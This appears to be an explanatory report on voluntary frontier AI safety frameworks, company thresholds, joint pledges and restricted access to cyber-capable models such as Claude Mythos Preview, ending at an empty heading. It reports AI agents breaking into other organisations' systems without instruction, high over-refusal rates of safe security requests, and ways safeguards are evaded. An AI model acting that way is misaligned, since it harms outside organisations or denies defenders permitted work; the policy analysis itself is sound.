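# Voluntary industry frameworks for frontier AI safety and restricted access to powerful models

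## What frontier models are and why companies limit who can use them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. "General-purpose" means the same model can write an essay, translate it, work through a proof and fix a computer program, whereas older AI systems each did only one such job. The best-known families are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini.

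Definitions of frontier models are loose because the most advanced models keep changing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines them as "particularly capable general-purpose AI". In 2023, four developers defined them as models that exceed the most advanced existing ones. Read literally, that definition covers only models that nobody has released yet, but common usage includes the best models already in service.

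The companies that build these models largely decide for themselves how to test them, how to safeguard them and who can use them. Many have explained how they will manage risk in voluntary frameworks, which they write and adopt by choice. Some frameworks cover a single developer, while joint pledges and shared rating scales cover several. In 2026 some developers also began restricting access, giving their strongest models, or versions with looser safeguards, only to users they had verified.

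### Safeguards, jailbreaks and dual use

A safeguard is any measure that makes a model harder to misuse. Developers usually combine several because any one can fail. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor accounts for suspicious patterns, and restrict who may have an account. Many also run a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as fiction or splitting it into pieces that look harmless.

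Jailbreaks are only part of the difficulty, because people also disagree about which requests to block in much of the most valuable work. Suppose a programmer who maintains a piece of web software asks a model to search the code for security flaws, then repairs the one it finds. An attacker with a copy of the same code could send the same request, get the same answer, and use it to break into any server that has not yet installed the repair. Abilities like this are called dual use because they have both legitimate and harmful uses.

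How much a model's answer helps an attacker depends on how much of the work the model does. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), a set of 430 test tasks built on known flaws, splits each task into three stages. The paper's example is a 2016 flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. A security analysis explains where the error lies. A proof of concept is an input that makes PHP crash, which shows that the flaw is real. An exploit gives the attacker a command line on someone else's server. The analysis is ordinary maintenance work, and the exploit is an attack tool. The proof of concept is harder to classify because a maintainer wants it to check a repair and an attacker wants it as a starting point.

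Saebo and colleagues had three security experts rate each proof of concept on a four-point scale, by how little work it would take to turn it into a usable attack. They then gave two AI models working proofs of concept and asked them for full exploits. With examples from the top of the scale, one model's successes rose from 15 to 26 out of 27 tasks and the other's from 21 to 26, so the ratings do reflect how much a proof of concept helps in building an exploit. But pairs of expert ratings matched exactly only about half the time, and roughly one pair in six fell on opposite sides of the line the researchers drew between safe and risky requests.

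AI models are worse at drawing that line. Of the ten that Saebo and colleagues tested, seven were closed-weight: the developer keeps the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) on its own servers. Five of those seven refused every unsafe request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The other two helped with some unsafe requests and were poor at telling low-risk proofs of concept from high-risk ones. The remaining three models were open-weight, which means anyone can download them. They rarely refused anything and succeeded on 59% to 64% of the unsafe requests whose results the researchers could check. The exact refusal rates depend on where one draws the line, but none of the ten models was both useful to defenders and unhelpful to attackers.

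AI developers have reason to consider who is making a request as well as what it says, because they can tell little from the text about what the sender will do with the answer. If a developer can establish that the sender maintains the software the request is about, it can relax a safeguard that it has to keep for strangers.

### Three choices with a powerful model

A developer that has trained a model with dangerous abilities can release it to all, hold it back, or give it to selected users.

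A developer can release a model to everyone in two ways, which have quite different drawbacks. One is to publish the weights, which lets defenders and attackers alike run the model on their own machines without asking anyone's permission. The developer can then neither monitor what attackers do with the model nor take it back. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), an analysis of how to release open-weight models safely, says they come with "no undo button". Users can bypass the built-in safeguards, or train the model further to change its behaviour, at little cost. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warns against treating this as proof of safety.

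The developer can instead keep the weights and sell access to anyone through its own service, closing the accounts of people who abuse the model. Attackers then have to find a jailbreak, but the safeguards also refuse some defenders' legitimate requests, at roughly the rates above. The developer also has to trust that its safeguards will hold against any paying customer. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a programme for defensive security work in *Project Glasswing* (2026) and wrote that it had no plans to make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. It said it needed better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs of models of that class before it could offer them widely.

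OpenAI set a precedent for holding back a model in 2019, when it delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early text generator. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on Anthropic's model, calls Mythos the first model since GPT-2 that its developer initially kept from public use altogether. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI acted on general caution about a model that turned out to be harmless, while Anthropic had a specific finding that its model could supply attackers with working exploits for most of the world's software.

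Withholding a model restricts defenders more reliably than attackers. According to *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of how to give cyber defenders an advantage through access to AI, adversaries can get around a refusal to release a model by using open models slightly behind the frontier, stealing an advanced model, or building their own, as a state intelligence service might. If they do, and defenders have nothing comparable, the result is an "offensive overhang", in which organisations grow steadily more exposed to tools they are not allowed to use themselves.

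The developer meanwhile forgoes the income and still has the model in-house, which is a risk in itself. Anthropic took a day to review Mythos Preview's behaviour before it let staff use an early version widely, in case the model damaged the company's own systems. Saebo and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. This happened during a cybersecurity evaluation, and nobody had directed the agents to do it. Frontier models refused to help Hugging Face with its defence, so it switched to open-weight models. One incident is little evidence of how often such things happen, but it does suggest that keeping a model in-house, or selling it with strict safeguards, is not enough to solve the problem.

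Developers can also limit access to selected users. In 2025, *Asymmetry by Design* described a hypothetical developer that builds a model able to find complex flaws in code. The developer gives vetted security researchers and open-source programmers early access so that they can repair widely used software before a broader release. Ten months later, Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview. Without human help, the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and browsers. In the system card, a published document about the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic called these abilities "inherently dual-use" and gave that as its reason for supplying the model to a small number of partners for defence.

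The selected defenders gain time to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. How much time they gain depends on how soon competitors release similar models. In this case it was not long, because OpenAI soon released GPT-5.5 to the public, with cyber abilities that Saebo and colleagues describe as comparable to Mythos's or marginally better.

Restricting access burdens some groups more than others. Defenders who are not approved have to wait, and they will often be the weaker ones. *Asymmetry by Design* gives an example of managed access to a high-risk system in which the organisations left out are those with little security expertise and little importance to others, such as small businesses. As a remedy, it proposes favouring defenders whose work also protects other people, such as software suppliers. Attackers lose direct access but can try to compromise the staff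 and accounts of approved organisations. The developer has the new job of checking applicants, controlling what each may do and watching for abuse, all for a much smaller market. Anthropic subsidised early use by committing up to $100 million in credits.

In practice, the three choices overlap. *Asymmetry by Design* arranges its options on a scale from promoting a tool to every defender, through managed access, to "Deny by Default". Even that strictest option normally leaves a few defenders with access. A developer can also restrict the same model differently for different users. Since October 2026, Anthropic has offered security professionals three access tiers, each with its own permitted uses and entry requirements, in which its classifiers block less than they do for the general public.

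### The organisations involved

The developers write the frameworks, build the safeguards and decide who can use their models. Several of them work together through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded on 26 July 2023. Their joint announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), lists four aims: advancing safety research, identifying good practice, sharing knowledge with governments and researchers, and supporting uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

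The Forum has since narrowed its purpose, dropping social applications from its list. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, it is a non-profit with three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help companies, governments and researchers exchange information. It focuses mainly on severe dangers, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. To join, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, that it has a record of safety work, and that it means to contribute. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats against them and worrying new capabilities.

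The Forum is a small organisation, with operating revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year, while its members spend billions. Its board consists of executives from six of the companies whose practices it studies. Rivals can use the Forum to compare notes and agree on good practice, but its mandates do not include inspecting or penalising members, as a regulator might.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models from companies that choose to take part. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it examine their models before public release, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements from 2024, which they had renegotiated, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward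 safety* (2026).

Standards bodies adopt technical standards, which are specifications for checking a product or an organisation. An unusual new body may join the established ones. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body for AI. The Straits Times (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, described it as modelled on the US regulator that oversees brokers and investment firms. It would reportedly be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

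Project Glasswing's launch partners included Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software access to the model. Many more organisations want access to defend their own systems but are not part of an access programme.

### From 2023 to the end of 2026

The first company frameworks appeared in 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework in December. In May 2024 a wider group of developers made joint commitments at a summit in Seoul. Project Glasswing, the first large restricted release, came on 7 April 2026. Two more sets of joint commitments followed that autumn. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. The other set,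 the Dumfries House Principles, came out of talks that King Charles III had convened in Scotland. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) reported the signing on 4 December.

None of these texts is a law or an adopted standard. Duball describes the White House commitments as "morally binding" in the headline of *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. One of the subject's two central questions is therefore what voluntary frameworks can achieve without the force of a standard or a law.

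The other question is what prevents companies from giving many more organisations, including those in other countries, access to restricted models. A good answer to the question about frameworks would not necessarily answer this one. Anthropic's best-known access decision was not to release Mythos Preview generally, and the company states in a footnote to the model's system card that this decision did not stem from the requirements of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

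## How a company's own safety framework works

A company framework is mainly a set of conditional promises. If a model can do a particular dangerous thing, the company will have particular protections in place before releasing the model or, in some cases, before training it further. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023. By December 2025 twelve developers had published a framework, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares them.

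### The working parts

A developer starts by identifying the harms it worries about and how a model could lead to them. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research come up most often. Automated research is included because it could make all the other dangers arrive sooner. Some developers also cover models that copy themselves to other servers, manipulate people on a large scale or deceive their developers.

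For each harm, the developer then sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives someone with basic training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 could. Capability thresholds are a compromise between setting the line by the amount of computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, and setting it by the estimated risk of a disaster, which is what people care about but is very hard to calculate.

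Developers then test the model. It may fail a dangerous task only because the tester gave it poor instructions or no tools, and a more patient attacker would succeed with it. Developers therefore try to draw out everything the model can do, a process called elicitation.

A model that reaches a threshold needs protection against both misuse by customers and theft. The classifiers and account checks on the company's own service address misuse by customers, but a thief who copies the weights can run the model without these safeguards. Most frameworks therefore set security requirements for the weights as well.

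Finally, someone in the company decides whether the protections are good enough for release. Many frameworks also set conditions for halting deployment, which means keeping a model from users, or halting development, which means no longer training it. Halting development is a far greater sacrifice for the company, and it matters most when the danger is theft or the model's behaviour inside the company.

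| Part | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Elicitation of full capabilities | 7 |

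All twelve frameworks include a procedure for changing them, so none of the commitments is permanent. The least common component is elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing. Its absence is easy to overlook because a model that passes a weak test looks the same as a safe one. METR recorded whether each framework included each component but did not measure how strong the components were. Its report also describes a version of Anthropic's framework that the company has since replaced.

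### One example: cyberattacks

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) covers most of these steps for one kind of harm. The Forum based it on discussions among its member companies, so it is a good record of what they agree on, but outsiders might want something stricter.

The company first breaks an attack into its steps and asks where attackers usually get stuck. A model adds much more risk by finding an unknown flaw for someone who could not have found one than by speeding up a step that was never difficult.

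Most of the member companies' thresholds describe either a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or one that carries out a whole attack by itself. The wording varies, however. As of January 2026, Amazon's threshold was a model that would let a moderately skilled person, with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. One of Meta's was the automated takeover of a fully patched corporate network. OpenAI had a "High" level for automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets and a "Critical" level, which includes developing working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help. A single model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's. Words like "significant" and "meaningful" add to the inconsistency, because nobody has agreed how much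 help they mean. The Forum also points out that the frameworks generally leave out the help a model might give to highly skilled, well-funded hackers, who may be able to do the most damage.

Developers use several kinds of test to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to solve a security puzzle, such as breaking into a prepared machine, within a set time. In a cyber range, it has to move from one machine to the next across a simulated network. Developers also use question sets and pay security experts to probe the model by hand. These tests can overstate or understate a model's ability. The training data may have included published solutions, which inflates the model's score. A cyber range has no defenders trying to remove the intruder, which makes it easier than a real network. Developers also give their models different tools, which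 makes results hard to compare between companies.

Attackers may already be able to do what a high-scoring model can do, so a high score does not show that the model makes them more dangerous. The Forum therefore recommends asking whether the model is significantly better than attackers' existing resources at tasks such as planning an attack, finding a zero-day, writing complex malware and gaining wider control of a system after breaking in. The most direct method is a controlled trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others with, say, a search engine. Such trials are rare. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, found that none had run one on the flagship model that the index assessed.

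How much a new model appears to add depends on the baseline it is compared with. Amazon compares its model with whatever research and tools are publicly available. If those include last year's AI models, each new model may add only a little, even though the whole series has added a great deal. OpenAI avoids this problem in biology by fixing its baseline at the tools of 2021.

The Forum recommends judging all the evidence together, but it does not know which combination of results would show that a model has crossed a threshold. Two companies have acted while still uncertain. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for AI research, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the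 next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and the views of experts. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, regardless of plans for release.

Each layer of safeguards has a known weakness:

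- Anyone who can train a model further can undo its training to refuse harmful requests.
- An attacker can get past classifiers by spreading a request over several accounts.
- Probes are small detectors that read the model's internal activity instead of its text. They are cheap to run but usually need retraining for every new model.
- Account monitoring catches some of what the classifiers miss, but human review is slow.

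Developers then test the layers one by one and all together, since a system can have weaknesses that none of its components has alone.

Cyber abilities can help defenders as well as attackers. The Forum expects companies to weigh that benefit against the risk, but it gives no formula for doing so. A company can account for defenders in the threshold itself. Another of Meta's thresholds covers the discovery and exploitation of critical zero-days in popular software "before defenders can find and patch them", so a model that helped defenders to keep pace would presumably not meet it. A company can also keep its general safeguards in place and relax them for vetted defenders. The Forum believes developers alone should not decide how much risk is acceptable in return for better defence.

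### Who decides, what they measure and what outsiders can check

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's main document is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version. In May 2026 the company added a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit new legal requirements, but OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older document "remains the foundation". Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, and METR's comparison covers version 3.0 of it.

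At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment may go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. The board and the trust must approve the decision only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rival models pose similar risks anyway. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leadership can override it, and reviewers for the Future of Life Institute recommended removing that power. The same reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a release without the executives' agreement. Executives at all three companies therefore normally make the final decision, though Anthropic specifies more clearly when others must be involved.

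The three also measure different things. OpenAI tracks three categories of capability, each with a High and a Critical threshold: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* adds risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control. Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets its Critical Capability Levels at the minimum abilities a model would need to do so. These levels cover misuse, automated machine-learning research and misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

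Anthropic's framework has four thresholds: help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Cyberattacks are not among them, which probably explains how the company could withhold Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability and still say that its framework had not required it to. The framework no longer lists specific controls for future, more capable models, because Anthropic found such lists too rigid. It now recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that its safeguards are adequate. This is more flexible, but Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

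OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (PF) has drawn similar criticism. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, found the new structure more sensible than the first version's. But it also said that the sections on safeguards generally do not specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

Anthropic allows the most outside checking. Every three to six months it publishes a redacted Risk Report on the dangers of its models and the state of its safeguards. At least 200 employees see the full text and could object if the public version were misleading. Anthropic must get an external review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. It must also get one if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the redactions would keep readers from judging the conclusions. Reviewers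 may not have a financial interest in the company, and they can publish anything except confidential details. About once a year a third party also checks whether Anthropic has followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

OpenAI does well on outside testing of models, but in at least one case the outside tests finished only after the model had been broadly used within the company. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no formal audit at Google DeepMind and somewhat less detailed reporting on individual models.

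### When a commitment becomes costly

Promises to halt are the part of a framework most likely to hurt the company that makes them. Anthropic had a firm promise of this kind until February 2026. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The commitment did not depend on what other developers did. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic had promised from the start to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

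On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with version 3.0. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding safeguards are now among its recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do together. If careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the others lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up the promise before being forced into such a pause.

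Three commitments that depend on competitors took its place. They use the term "highly capable" for a model that crosses the automated-research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
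| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case for its safety | To match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

These conditions are hard to meet because both promises of delay require good evidence about what rivals have built or will soon build. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the promises apply. The promises also do not cover the most likely case, a close race in which some competitors are careless. In that case, Anthropic says it would strongly consider a delay but does not promise one. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

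Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected the loss of hard commitments to upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied in effect that people had not understood the policy that way. In his view, the revision broke promises that many of them had relied on when making important decisions.

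Both can be right, since people make plans around a promise even when it has an escape clause. The main disagreement is about what one company would achieve by pausing alone. If rivals would carry on, Anthropic's argument is good. But a firm promise can also put pressure on rivals and give governments something to build on, much more than a promise that depends on what rivals do. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". According to the institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped their commitments to pause.

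### A threshold met in November 2026

Nine months after the revision, Anthropic reported that it had met its threshold for automated research. The company meets this threshold if a model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

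"Double" here means two years' worth of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Progress at double the rate would then be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year, not an 18-fold one. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that progress at a constant or slowing rate would not count, even if it would have been much slower without AI's help.

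The company's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted text, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

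Anthropic made the announcement in the documents it filed before selling shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions of them. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it wrote that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold.

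The two statements are compatible, since one is about a model and the other about a trend. It also makes sense to count expectations, because by the time test scores show that research has sped up, the research is already done. But outsiders cannot check a forecast that the company does not disclose. The filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

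It is also unclear what Anthropic now has to do. Its plans for this threshold include logging all critical AI development and having AI search the logs for threats, running ambitious security projects, and testing its models systematically for misalignment. External review is automatic for "highly capable" models, but Anthropic has not named one. If such a model is imminent, the first promise of delay in the table above could apply, but only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic has said it is still evaluating the implications.

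On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This is evidence that a developer may hold back without having firmly promised to. But a pause in general release is much narrower than a halt to training, and the company can end it whenever it likes.

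### Grades and compliance

The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, is the broadest attempt to grade what companies do. Its staff collected public evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June and sent each company a survey, which five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in six areas, and the institute averaged them. For safety frameworks, the experts considered four indicators from SaferAI, a non-profit that publishes its own ratings of frameworks: how a company identifies risks, whether it turns them into measurable thresholds, how it reduces them, and who is responsible.

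| Company | Safety framework | Overall score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | C- | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

The reviewers' main complaint was that thresholds are rarely quantitative, so the public cannot tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. They also found binding authority and independent oversight weak at every company they reviewed. xAI's published framework has no defined decision-maker or oversight body, which in their view makes its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

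The order of the companies is more informative than the exact grades. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework but scored almost as well as xAI in that column, because they had signed general safety commitments and have dedicated safety teams. The experts could weight the indicators as they liked, and their individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot see how far they disagreed. Answering the institute's own survey counts towards the score for information sharing. Most importantly, the institute had to assume that official company reports were true, so readers can use an index like this to identify vague promises, but usually not to find out that a company has quietly broken a clear one.

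There is less evidence on whether companies keep their promises, and much of it comes from the companies themselves. In October 2024 Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the first version of its policy. One round of tests was three days late, and some tests left out basic elicitation techniques. Anthropic had also changed its autonomy tests in a way the policy arguably did not allow, and its tests in one field were not designed to establish the required safety margin. It judged that all four posed minimal risk. It responded to the late tests by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. That may well have been sensible, but it shows how a company that writes its own rules can respond to a breach by relaxing the rule.

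Public goals with dates are easier to follow. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. The deadline was 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as met on 6 October 2026, after the company's own comparison of an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September.

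METR's reviews are more thorough because METR sees private material. When METR reviewed the automated-research section of the August Risk Report, Anthropic gave it extensive non-public data and the private version of the report. METR could therefore check the public text against this material, and according to Zinner, it thought the public version understated the acceleration.

Even a reviewer with this much access can pass on only part of what it learns. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because it said this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations,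 and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together.

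## What companies have promised jointly

A developer that puts a strict rule in its own framework takes on a burden that its rivals don't. Joint pledges are an attempt to share that burden. Suppose two developers are each considering an extra month of testing before a release. If both wait, neither loses customers to the other, but if only one waits, its rival gets a month's head start. Both might prefer that everyone waits and still release early, because each fears the other will. A pledge gives each some reason to expect the other to wait. Both are still tempted to go first, so the pledge works only if breaking it has consequences, such as a damaged reputation, and if others can find out that it was broken.

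A joint pledge also commits several companies to the same wording. Individual company frameworks are hard to compare because developers choose their own thresholds and measure different things. If six companies publicly promise the same thing by the same date, anyone can check which of them kept the promise.

Some joint arrangements are not public. On 4 August 2026, US officials met executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to discuss a voluntary framework under which the government would review frontier models before launch. There was no plan to publish the details, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. It prevents companies that have not seen the rules from following them,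 and the public from checking whether the others comply.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

Eight weeks later, on 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a public pledge at the White House, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. President Donald Trump also signed it and posted it on social media. The pledge has fewer than 400 words and makes four substantive points, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

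The idea for the pledge reportedly came from Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, one of the companies it covers. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, cited an unnamed source who said that Zuckerberg started thinking about it at a state dinner about a week before the signing. According to Stan (2026), in *'This is a start'*, reports say that Zuckerberg also drafted the text, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

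Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes much of the text. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to have "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".
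2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the whole arrangement, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and good practice, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

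The words about hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents involving their models. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. The wording does not rule out hacking that a company intends, such as a security test on its own network.

The four points set no capability thresholds and include no promise to delay or withhold a dangerous model. A company could monitor a model as promised, learn that it is dangerous, and still release it without breaking the letter of the pledge.

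The external audit is probably the most valuable of the four promises, because it brings in someone from outside the company. But the auditor only assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. One developer might have a classifier designed to block almost every request for help with nerve agents, while another might have an employee read a small sample of conversations once a week. Both could pass the audit, but the first would protect the public far better.

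The company also chooses its auditor. Each company is to "partner with" an "auditor or evaluator," a phrase that could cover both an accountancy firm that checks records and a research group that tests the models. Financial auditors have a similar conflict of interest, since the companies they examine pay them. US law reduces this conflict at publicly traded companies by having independent directors appoint the auditor. Regulators inspect the larger audit firms, and shareholders can read the auditor's opinion. The Joint Commitment also includes a committee of independent directors but does not have it choose the auditor, and none of the four points requires a company to publish the auditor's findings.

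Unless the audits are published, they do little to reassure rivals. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' risk reduction, for example, applies only if there is strong evidence about how safe the competitors' models are. An audit of a competitor might provide that evidence, but the report goes to the competitor's own board.

### What "morally binding" means

The phrase "morally binding" is Trump's. Duball reported that he told reporters AI companies should police themselves and praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had already seen. In The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, he calls the agreement "almost like a constitution, in a way" and stresses the importance of the people who signed it.

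However, courts enforce a constitution, while the White House announced no mechanism for enforcing the Joint Commitment. In practice, "morally binding" seems to mean that the heads of these companies gave their word in public, to one another and to the president. A company that broke its word would risk embarrassment and perhaps the displeasure of an administration that can make it harder to do business. That risk may deter a company from breaking a promise that is easy to check, such as hiring an auditor, but it is a weaker deterrent against poor internal controls, which the public cannot see.

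When asked about harmful uses of AI, Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball pointed out that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can take action against companies that mislead consumers. If a company falsely claimed to have passed an audit, the commission might treat the claim as deceptive. A voluntary promise can therefore gain some legal force if a company advertises that it has kept the promise, but not if the company says nothing.

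### Comparison with Seoul and Dumfries House

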